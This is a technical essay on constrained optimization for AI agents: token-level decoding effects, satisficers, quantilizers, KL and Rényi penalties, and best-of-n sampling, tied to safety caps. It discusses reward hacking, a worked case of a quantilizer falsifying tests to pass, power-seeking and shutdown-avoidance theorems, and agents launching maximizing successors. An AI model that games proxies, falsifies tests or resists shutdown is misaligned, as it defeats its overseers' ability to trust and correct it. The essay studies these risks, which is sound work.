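An agent built on a language model acts through whole strings, such as a command or an email, but its choice rule picks one token at a time. An axiom can therefore hold for every choice of token but fail for the resulting choice among strings.

Suppose an agent writes two-word commands. The first word is "delete" or "archive", with probability 0.5 each. After "delete" comes "drafts" with probability 0.98 or "everything" with 0.02, and after "archive" comes "drafts" or "inbox" with 0.5 each. The agent therefore writes "delete everything" 1% of the time. Now the system forbids "delete drafts" by masking, which blocks any token that can't lead to a permitted command. "Delete" is still allowed because one permitted command begins with it, and the agent still writes it half the time. Only "everything" can follow it, so the probability of "delete everything" rises from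 1% to 50%.

Every token choice here satisfies Luce's IIA, but the choice among commands does not. If it did, "delete everything" would have risen only to 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, and its odds against "archive inbox" would have stayed at 1 to 25 instead of becoming 2 to 1. Masking does preserve regularity, since permitting more commands can never raise the probability of any token in a command that was already permitted. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that to get the right distribution, the system would have to weight each token by the model's probability of then completing a permitted string. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a case in which a model is equally likely to write any of 17 valid strings and masking makes their probabilities unequal. Redrawing whole commands until one is permitted avoids the distortion, but it is slow when most commands are forbidden.

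Temperature has a similar problem. Raising β for each token sharpens the choice of tokens, but doesn't produce a softmax rule over strings. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. A softmax over strings divides every string's weight by the same total, while token-level softmax divides by a separate total at each step, which depends on the words so far. For example, suppose one first word has probability 0.4 and a single continuation, and another has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations. If we double β, a softmax over strings starts with the 0.4 word 73% of the time, but token-level softmax does so only 31% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that sharpening token by token favors words with many unlikely continuations, while sharpening whole strings favors words with a few likely ones. *The Optimal Decoder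 is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that the two nearly agree when the effect of the remaining text varies little from one candidate token to the next.

Truncation can reverse which of two strings is more probable. Suppose the two most likely first words have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The two most likely continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.45 after the first word, and 0.3 and 0.1 after the second. The most likely string starting with the first word then has probability 0.25, and the most likely string starting with the second has 0.12. Top-2 sampling changes these to 0.29 and 0.33, so monotonicity fails for the strings although it holds in the weak sense at every token.

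In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing this distortion helps. They applied the same cuts but rescaled the probabilities of whole strings instead of rescaling at each token, and sampled approximately from the result. On language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the undistorted versions mostly produced worse text, while the usual versions wrote longer and less repetitive passages. They measured quality by similarity to human writing, which is little evidence of whether an agent's actions are safe.

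Compounding also weakens the probability cap. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the model's probability at each step, so no token becomes more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as likely as under the untruncated model. If we take that model as the base distribution, this is exactly a cap with q = 0.9. But the factors multiply, so over 100 tokens the bound for a whole string rises to about 38,000 times its original probability, and a useful cap on an agent's behavior has to apply to whole actions rather than to each token.

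## Satisficers and quantilizers

Truncation removes the actions an agent ranks lowest. But if the proxy value is wrong, the dangerous actions may be at the top of the ranking, because overrated actions end up there. One safeguard is to have the agent accept an action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes as behavior organized around an aspiration level.

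### Any action above a threshold

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a satisficer as an agent that picks uniformly among the actions whose expected value reaches a threshold t. A designer also has to decide what the agent does when no action reaches t. The simplest fallback is to pick uniformly from all the actions. The agent in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* instead explores actions it has rarely tried.

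With this fallback and t = 0, the satisficer picks each option in {a, b} with probability 1/2, and adding c, which is below the threshold, doesn't change these probabilities. Like a permanent filter with two levels, the rule satisfies Luce's Choice Axiom. It is also regular and weakly monotone. It is not strictly monotone, because a is no more likely than b. It also violates copy invariance, because adding a copy of a lowers b's probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

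Satisficing doesn't guarantee a probability cap. With a uniform base over a, b and c and q = 1/2, the cap is 2/3 for each action. The satisficer stays within it at t = 0, but at t = 0.5 it always chooses a. If m of n actions reach the threshold, each of them is n/m times as likely as under uniform choice, and m depends on the values the designer distrusts. If the only action that reaches an ambitious threshold is overrated, the satisficer always chooses it, as a maximizer would. Looser definitions require only that the chosen action be acceptable, so they count a maximizer as a satisficer whenever some action reaches the threshold.

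### Aiming at an average

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) sets a target for the agent's expected total score instead of a threshold for each action. The agent can track several scores at once, and a higher score need not be better. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost.

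When actions have a single score, the agent draws a candidate action by any method the designer chooses. If the candidate scores above the target, the agent finds a second action that scores below the target, and vice versa. It then randomizes between the two so that the average score meets the target, giving the candidate as much probability as possible. After each step, it computes a new target for its current state that keeps the expected total for the whole task acceptable. If the agent's model of its environment is correct, this procedure guarantees that it meets any feasible target.

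Suppose the target is 0.5 and the agent draws both actions uniformly from those eligible. From {a, b} it must choose each half the time. From {a, b, c} it chooses them with probabilities 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so adding the worst action makes the best one more likely. The average is p(a) − p(c), so any rule that hits this target and gives c any chance must choose a more than half the time. Regularity and Luce's IIA therefore fail. With a target of −0.5 the agent must choose c more often than a, so monotonicity also fails, this time by design. Copy invariance holds on {a, b}, where the target fixes b's probability, but fails on {a, b, c}, where adding a copy of c lowers b's probability from 0.25 to about 0.17.

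A target limits how often the agent can take actions that the proxy greatly overrates. If no action scores below 0 and the target is 0.5, an action that the proxy scores at 10 can have a probability of at most 0.05, because a higher probability would push the average score above the target. But the target gives much less protection against an action that the proxy overrates only slightly. If one action scores 1 and a thousand others score 0, the agent has to take the first one half the time, which is about 500 times as often as under uniform choice. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, but only as one of several optional criteria, so this doesn't guarantee a cap on how much more often the agent takes an action than the default policy would.

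Another of their optional criteria reverses the entropy bonus by penalizing states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They measure this by the largest entropy the agent could produce, which is the soft Bellman value with β = 1 and no reward, plus the entropy of the environment's own randomness.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A quantilizer takes the probability cap as given and optimizes as far as the cap allows. Rank the actions from highest to lowest proxy value, and let G(x) be the total base probability of the actions ranked above x. The quantilizer's probabilities are

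p(x) = min(γ(x), max(0, q − G(x))) / q.

The agent works down the ranking, giving each action γ(x)/q, the most the cap permits, until the probabilities add up to one. The last action to receive any probability may get less than its maximum, and every action below it gets zero. Taylor's definition allows ties to be broken arbitrarily, but in the examples below tied actions share their probability in proportion to the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer ends up choosing the highest-ranked action with positive base probability.

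One way to run a quantilizer is to draw from the base distribution until a draw falls in the top fraction q, which takes 1/q draws on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is another natural way to build one. (Best-of-n sampling, which takes the best of a fixed number of draws, is a close relative.)

The cap's limit on expected harm, 1/q times that of the base distribution, has a one-line proof. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action x, which the proxy misses. Since p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every action,

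Σ p(x) h(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q) h(x) = (1/q) × Σ γ(x) h(x).

The proof uses only the cap and the assumption that costs are never negative, so it applies to every rule that obeys the cap. Conversely, if a rule gives some action x probability greater than γ(x)/q, a hidden cost on that action alone breaks the bound.

Taylor also proved that no rule under the same cap has a higher expected proxy value than the quantilizer. Any other rule under the cap assigns some high-ranked action less than its maximum probability and assigns the difference to lower-ranked actions. Moving that probability back to the higher-ranked action never lowers the expected proxy value.

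These two results show how to choose q. Suppose the proxy values under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the base distribution's average hidden cost is 0.02. The top fraction q then has an average proxy value of 1 − q/2, so the agent's true value is guaranteed to be at least

1 − q/2 − 0.02/q.

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.2, at 0.8, compared with 0.48 for pure imitation. At q = 0.02, the average proxy value rises to 0.99, but the guarantee falls to −0.01.

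### Hidden benefits and corrupted rewards

The guarantee is weaker if the proxy also misses good effects. Carey assumes that the base distribution's average hidden effect is no worse than −k, and that no action has a hidden benefit above c. The guarantee is then the average proxy value minus k/q minus c × (1 − q)/q. For example, suppose 90% of human actions have a hidden effect of +1 and the other 10% have a hidden effect of −9. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the proxy ranks the harmful tenth highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only harmful actions, each with a hidden effect of −9.

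If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. The case for quantilizers therefore rests on tasks where what the designer forgot to specify can do much more harm than good.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that was easy to exploit. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, but its real task was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, and they achieved more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three environments. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer did clearly better in the hopping task at q = 0.01, but quantilizers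 did somewhat worse in a car-driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only environment where the theory gave a guarantee. A small q also leaves few demonstrations to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a related result for an agent that knows only that at most m of its n states report false rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have true rewards below it. The agent can also reach any state and stay there. It visits them all, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and remains in it. At least (1 − δ)n states qualify, so the chosen state is honest with probability at least 1 − m/((1 − δ)n). With δ = 1 − √(m/n), the regret per step, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best policy, is at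 most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. Agents that maximize reward can lose almost 1 per step under the same conditions.

The paper also gives an example where softmax and ε-greedy do much worse than the quantilizing agent. One action leads to an honest state, and many others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Agents using softmax or ε-greedy spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, while the quantilizing agent spends only half its time there. But this advantage comes from choosing among states instead of actions. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over actions would also usually reach the corrupt state, and softmax applied to the two states would choose each about half the time at a moderate β. The paper notes that sampling among high-reward policies has the same weakness, because most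 of them may get their reward from one corrupt state. The general version of the quantilizing agent therefore samples among policies that get their reward from different states.

### Adding options and copies

The table shows the three rules on the standard menus. The quantilizer has a uniform base distribution on each menu.

| Rule | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | {a, a′, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, t = 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
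| Aspiration, target 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

On {a, b}, action a has a base probability of 1/2, which fills the top half, so the quantilizer always takes it. Adding c lowers every base probability to 1/3, so a fills only part of the top half and b fills the rest. The agent never takes c, but adding it raises b's probability from 0 to 1/3, which violates regularity, much as under nucleus sampling. Adding c also lowers the average proxy value from 1 to 0.67.

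The quantilizer can't satisfy regularity here without giving up some proxy value. It always chooses a from {a, b}, so regularity would require b's probability to stay at zero when c is added. The cap limits a's probability to 2/3, so the remaining 1/3 would have to go to c, the worst action.

A designer who prefers regularity can keep a fixed amount of base weight instead of a fixed share. If each action has a weight of 1 and the agent keeps the top 1.5 units, it chooses a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, whether or not c is present. The rule is regular on all menus whose total weight is at least the fixed amount, because a new action can only push others down the ranking. But 1.5 units are half the weight of a menu of three actions and 1.5% of the weight of a menu of a hundred, so q shrinks and the cap loosens as the menu grows.

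The quantilizer appears to pass the duplicate test in the table only because b already had probability 0. On {a, b, c}, adding a copy of a gives a and its copy half of the base probability. Together they fill the top half, so b falls from 1/3 to 0. Adding a copy of c instead lowers each option's base probability to 1/4, so a falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and b rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Both changes come from the uniform base, which gives every new copy a full share. If a and its copy a′ instead split a's original 1/3, the top half consists of a, a′ and half of b's share. Each of the three then has probability 1/3, so b's probability doesn't change. The quantilizer is copy invariant whenever its base distribution is, because copies have the same proxy value and are adjacent in the ranking. A base distribution learned from people may be close to copy invariant, since people don't attempt a plan more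 often just because it can be phrased in more ways.

### What constant odds cost under a cap

A rule that satisfies Luce's IIA can also obey a cap on every menu, but it has to give up some proxy value. The size of this loss follows from a short derivation, which is original here and doesn't come from the works cited. Suppose the base distribution itself has constant odds, as a uniform one does, and let r(x) be an action's Luce weight divided by its base weight. On any menu,

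p(x) / γ(x) = r(x) / R,

where R is the average of r over the menu, weighted by base probability. The cap requires r(x) ≤ R/q.

Now consider menus on which x has a tiny share of the base probability and nearly all the rest belongs to y, or to actions with the same relative weight as y. On these menus R is close to r(y), so the cap holds on all of them only if

r(x) / r(y) ≤ 1/q.

No action's weight relative to the base may be more than 1/q times another's. This condition is also sufficient, because R is at least the smallest r on the menu.

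Suppose there are ten actions, each with base probability 0.1. One scores 1, the other nine score 0, and q = 0.1. The quantilizer takes the best action with probability 0.1/0.1 = 1. Under the Luce rule, the best action's weight can be at most ten times that of each other action, so its probability is at most 10/(10 + 9), or about 53%.

This loss arises because the same weights must also obey the cap on larger menus. On the menu of ten, the cap is 1 and excludes nothing, so a Luce rule designed for that menu alone could take the best action almost every time. If the largest menu has one good action and 99 others, the weight ratio can be 11 instead of 10, and the probability of the good action on the menu of ten is 55%. If the largest menu has 20 actions, the ratio can be 19 and the probability is 68%.

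On large menus the two rules hardly differ. With one good action among a hundred, the quantilizer takes it 10% of the time and a Luce rule with a ratio of 10 takes it 9.2%. Whenever some actions score 1 and the rest 0, the capped Luce rule takes a good action at least half as often as the quantilizer. That loss may be acceptable for an agent whose tools change often, because the Luce rule keeps regularity and constant odds. For an agent with a short, stable menu, those benefits matter less and the loss can be large.

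### The choice of base distribution

MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer's behavior depends strongly on the base distribution. *Explained Simply* describes quantilizers as choosing from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, which is true only if the base distribution makes extreme actions rare. Under a uniform base over everything an agent can propose, a dangerous plan with a thousand trivial variants is not rare, because each variant counts separately.

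Imitating people avoids that problem but creates another when the task is hard. Suppose one human attempt in 10,000 solves a task honestly, while three in 10,000 appear to solve it by falsifying the test. If the proxy scores both the same, a quantilizer that keeps only apparent successes needs q = 0.0004, and it cheats 75% of the time. The cap still holds, but at that q it allows cheating to be 2,500 times as common as in human attempts. Quantilizers are therefore most useful when a moderately lucky person would do well enough.

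### Repeated decisions

The increases in probability that a quantilizer allows at each decision multiply over a whole plan, as they do with nucleus sampling over many tokens. Suppose a disaster takes five steps in a row, and a person would take each step 1% of the time, so that the base probability of all five is one in ten billion. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 may take all five with certainty, while an agent that quantilizes once over complete plans, with the same q, takes them with a probability of at most one in a hundred million.

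If each decision has its own separate cost, a weaker form of the bound still holds. The expected costs add up, and their total is at most 1/q times the total under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to tasks with many states, assuming that costs are independent. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so quantilizing such a task isn't fundamentally harder than maximizing. But even without compounding, a ruinous action with a probability of 1% per decision has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a hundred decisions.

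### Successors and bits

Another objection is that an agent might build or start a maximizer. A satisficer might do so because maximizing is an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI replies that it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize, because a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer if doing so is rare in the base distribution. However, a quantilizer ranks plans by proxy value alone, and a maximizing successor may well score higher than one that quantilizes. The only protection is the cap, so it matters how often people delegate to optimizers. If 5% of human solutions involve running a program that searches for the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may do so every time.

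A more technical objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. In a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about one draw in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q. A maximizer can match the quantilizer by giving the position of such a draw, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, the best n-bit string is one of 2ⁿ equally likely strings, so a quantilizer over those strings with q = 2⁻ⁿ also finds it. Critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI's output, which they already consider inadequate.

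The equivalence is about proxy value, but safety depends on what the bits are used to select. Twenty bits are enough to write a very short destructive command. If the bits are instead used to choose from a freshly drawn list of 1/q human plans, any particular plan x is on the list with probability at most γ(x)/q, so the maximizer's probability of choosing x has the same cap as the quantilizer's. The objection does show how little optimization a quantilizer performs. Finding a plan that people would produce once in a billion attempts takes about 30 bits, and setting q to one in a billion could also make a rare disaster a billion times more likely.

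### Do these agents seek power?

Turner and Tadepalli show that limiting optimization doesn't by itself remove a tendency to keep options open. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach one of two fruits. They assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible orders. Death is the best outcome in two of the orders, and there a softmax agent with β = 1 survives less than 1% of the time. In the other four, it survives more than 99% of the time.

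They prove that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many reassignments of the utilities make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller. A copy is a set that matches the original once some outcomes trade places, and its outcomes may have different values. The result covers any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected values of the options, including maximizers, satisficers, softmax agents and quantilizers with a uniform base. For example, suppose the agent survives in two of three possible outcomes and dies in the third. A uniform quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second-best with probability 1/3, so survival is more likely than death in four of the six ways to rank the outcomes. They call this a tendency to seek power because surviving leaves more outcomes within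 reach.

The same result covers an agent that ignores its utilities and picks an outcome uniformly. That agent survives two-thirds of the time only because two of the three outcomes involve survival. So the theorem describes how many value assignments lead to a behavior, which does not necessarily measure how strongly any particular agent pursues it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget to new goals, and that the agents they produce will therefore tend to seek power in the real world.

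In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes arguments that infer catastrophe from such theorems. Thorstad focuses on an earlier theorem about optimal agents by Turner and other colleagues, but says that many of the same points should carry over to later results, including this one. Thorstad argues that a proof that agents avoid shutdown doesn't show that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave or how easily it could have ended up with other values. For example, a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her doesn't become more likely to commit a crime because we list blackmail and murder as other options.

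Thorstad then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most value assignments favor entering it and never leaving. Either this solves the shutdown problem, or a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally and the counting argument fails. This resembles the duplicate problem because the conclusion depends on whether the modeler counts similar outcomes once or many times.

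Thorstad's criticism is strongest against treating the share of rearrangements as the probability that training produces a power-seeking agent, because that probability depends on the training, which the theorem doesn't model. But Thorstad's reply also assumes that training will make the harmful rearrangements unlikely, and a designer who doubts the proxy can't assume that.

A quantilizer with a non-uniform base distribution can do without either assumption. Suppose people in the agent's position accept shutdown 90% of the time and otherwise continue in one of two ways. With q = 0.5, the combined probability of the two ways of continuing is at most 0.1/0.5 = 20%, so the agent accepts shutdown at least 80% of the time under all six orders of the utilities.

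## KL-penalized policies and best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer limits each action's probability separately. Developers of language models more often use one of two other methods to keep an agent near its base distribution. One subtracts a penalty from the agent's expected proxy value that grows as its policy moves away from the base. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n actions from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. The base is usually an existing language model, an action is a whole reply, and the proxy value comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score replies.

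### The policy behind a KL penalty

Call the ratio p(x)/γ(x) an action's multiplier. It is the number of times as likely the action is under the agent's policy as under the base distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy p from the base γ is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the actions the policy takes:

KL(p, γ) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / γ(x)).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The agent maximizes

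Σ p(x) v(x) − (1/β) KL(p, γ),

so a small β means a heavy penalty. The solution is

p*(x) = γ(x) exp(β × v(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ γ(y) exp(β × v(y)).

To prove this, we solve the formula for v(x), which gives v(x) = (1/β) log(p*(x)/γ(x)) + (1/β) log Z, and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy p, the objective then equals

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p, p*).

Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero only when p is p*. Training algorithms reach this policy only approximately.

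If the base policy is uniform over m actions, the KL divergence is log m minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty works like the entropy bonus and the result is softmax. But Z is now an average instead of a sum, so the menu's value, (1/β) log Z, no longer includes a bonus for length. A choice aversion of κ = 1 removed the same bonus.

Pitis points out that the policy is a Luce rule whose weights, γ(x) exp(β × v(x)), include the base distribution. The odds of a against b are

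p(a)/p(b) = [γ(a)/γ(b)] × exp(β × (v(a) − v(b))).

The second factor doesn't depend on the menu, so Luce's IIA holds exactly when the base has constant odds. The base has constant odds if a fixed model proposes replies and a filter removes some of them, but it may not if listing a new tool in the model's prompt changes how often the model proposes the old ones. When IIA holds, so does regularity, because every action with positive base probability keeps a positive probability.

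KL-penalized policies violate monotonicity by design. If the base policy chooses b 90% of the time and a 10% of the time, then at β = ln 3 the agent still chooses b 75% of the time, although a is worth more.

Adding duplicates of an option leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged only if the base splits the original's probability among the copies. With a uniform base and β = ln 3, adding a copy of a to {a, b} lowers b from 0.25 to 0.14, as under softmax. If a and its copy instead share the original's base probability of 1/2, they get 0.375 each and b keeps 0.25. But the base odds of a to b then change when the copy is added, so the agent no longer satisfies IIA. A language model trained on human writing may already split its probability in roughly this way.

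### The multiplier has no fixed limit

Under a KL penalty, the multiplier of action x is exp(β × v(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(β × v) under the base. As with softmax, if all values lie within a range of width R, the multiplier is at most exp(βR), which gives a cap with q = exp(−βR). For example, a cap of 100 requires βR to be at most 4.6.

Without such a range, the only limit is that the probability can't exceed one. Suppose the base takes a ruinous action once in 10,000 decisions, every other action has a proxy value of 0, and β is 1. If the ruinous action has a proxy value of 5, the agent takes it 1.5% of the time. At 10 it takes it 69% of the time, and at 15 it takes it 99.7% of the time. The penalty therefore protects against moderate overrating but not severe overrating, which a cap is meant to guard against.

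Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). That doesn't usefully cap the multiplier either, because the divergence averages the multiplier's logarithm. A policy with a divergence of 1 can take the ruinous action 15% of the time, a multiplier of about 1,500. If the base took that action a hundred times less often, only once in a million decisions, the same divergence would still allow it 9.5% of the time. A cap on the multiplier does limit the divergence, because if no multiplier exceeds 1/q, the average logarithm can't exceed log(1/q).

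### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues formalize this weakness. They write the proxy value as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base, some policy has an average proxy value as high as we like and a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as we like.

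The proof raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t, for a fixed c, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average, however large t is. Suppose the base exceeds t with probability 1/t². With c = 10 and t = 1,000, this probability rises from one in a million to 1%, and the average rises by about 20 at a KL divergence of 0.08. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00015. But if the base has a light tail and exceeds t with probability exp(−t), the same c gives a gain of about 10 and a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

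If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base can't have a much higher average V, so its enormous proxy value comes almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the formula for the KL-penalized policy, the average weight Z is infinite for every β above zero, so the objective has no maximum.

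This result doesn't require the error X to be independent of the true value V, but their reassuring result does. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. They give an example to show that light tails aren't enough without independence. Let V have a standard normal distribution. When V lies between −1 and 1, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise X is zero. The proxy is then right on average at every level of V, but nearly all actions with extremely high proxy values have V between −1 and 1 and a large error, so their average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

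The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. They also checked whether the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. Scores for random texts and for texts from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

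Bounding the proxy value prevents the catastrophe. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes one way to do this, which is to replace the score with the estimated probability that people would prefer the reply to a reference reply. But bounds can introduce their own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its rewards stopped falling beyond a certain loss, it would have no reason to avoid larger ones.

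### What later work adds

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a proxy becomes useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true value is small. Selecting for a high proxy value then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore does not reliably predict the damage when the error and the true value are dependent.

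For normally distributed goals and errors, they find that the true value keeps rising with the proxy, provided the goal varies more than the error. The proviso matters. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, an action with proxy value m has an average true value of

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

with both means set to zero. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, this is −m/4, so more optimization makes things worse even though every tail is light.

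Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D(p, γ) = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ γ(x) (p(x)/γ(x))^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and higher values of α give more weight to large multipliers. At infinite α it is the logarithm of the largest multiplier, so bounding it is the same as imposing a probability cap, and the best policy under that bound is a quantilizer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any α above 1 and a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, bounding the divergence also bounds the average proxy value.

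They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter reward model provided the "gold" score, which stood in for the true value. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept growing. Under a Rényi penalty with α between 2 and 10, the gold score rose and leveled off. The difference was similar when the policy attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. Part of the Rényi penalty's advantage may come from its being stronger, because they gave every divergence the same coefficient, and for these values of α a policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence.

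The χ² penalty, which measures the average squared distance of the multipliers from 1, is closely related to order 2. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the policy it produces:

p(x) = γ(x) × max(0, β × (v(x) − λ)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. If values lie within a range of width R, no multiplier exceeds 1 + βR. At βR = 5 that is 6, against 148 for the KL penalty. However, the threshold λ depends on the menu, as it does in sparsemax, so this protection costs the rule its constant odds.

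### Best-of-n sampling

Let F(x) be the base probability of drawing an action with a proxy value no higher than that of x, and F⁻(x) the probability of drawing a strictly lower one. If no two actions have the same value, best-of-n picks x with probability

p(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ,

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than x, and the second is the probability that they all score lower.

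The multiplier never exceeds n. Best-of-n can pick x only if at least one of the n draws is x. Each draw is x with probability γ(x), so the probability of this is at most n × γ(x). This holds for any proxy values, including ties. Best-of-n therefore obeys the probability cap with q = 1/n, and the quantilizer's bound on expected harm applies to it unchanged. Best-of-100 takes the ruinous action from the KL example at most 1% of the time, however high its proxy value. Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy values, so raising each one to the 8th power, as Zhang and colleagues did, would not change its choice probabilities.

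The table compares the rules on the standard menus, with a uniform base on each.

| Rule | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | {a, a′, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = ln 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
| χ² penalty, β = 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

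From {a, b}, best-of-2 picks b only when both draws are b, which has probability 1/4. Adding c raises this to 1/3, because b is now also picked when one draw is b and the other is c. This violates regularity. It also violates IIA, because the odds of a against b fall from 3 to 5/3. The χ² penalty raises b's probability by the same amount. Duplicates affect best-of-n in the same way as the quantilizer. If a and its copy split a's base probability, b's probability stays at 1/4.

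Best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n can each multiply an action's base probability by at most n. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in the top 1/n by n and drops the rest. Best-of-n approaches a multiplier of n only near the very top, and for large n it picks an action from outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time. With n = 10 and many actions, each rare under the base, the quantilizer's choice outranks a fresh draw from the base 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. But best-of-10 stays closer to the base, with a KL divergence of 1.4 instead of 2.3, and is easier to run because it doesn't require knowing where the top tenth begins.

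Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though many papers treat it as the exact value. With two equally likely actions, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

### Measuring over-optimization

A cap of n still allows more harm as n grows. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error under the base policy. Since no multiplier exceeds n, the mean squared error under best-of-n is at most n times as large, so the average error is at most √n times the base policy's root-mean-square error. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-100 may overrate its choices by up to 0.5 on average. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In their tests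 on grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-n first rose with n and then fell.

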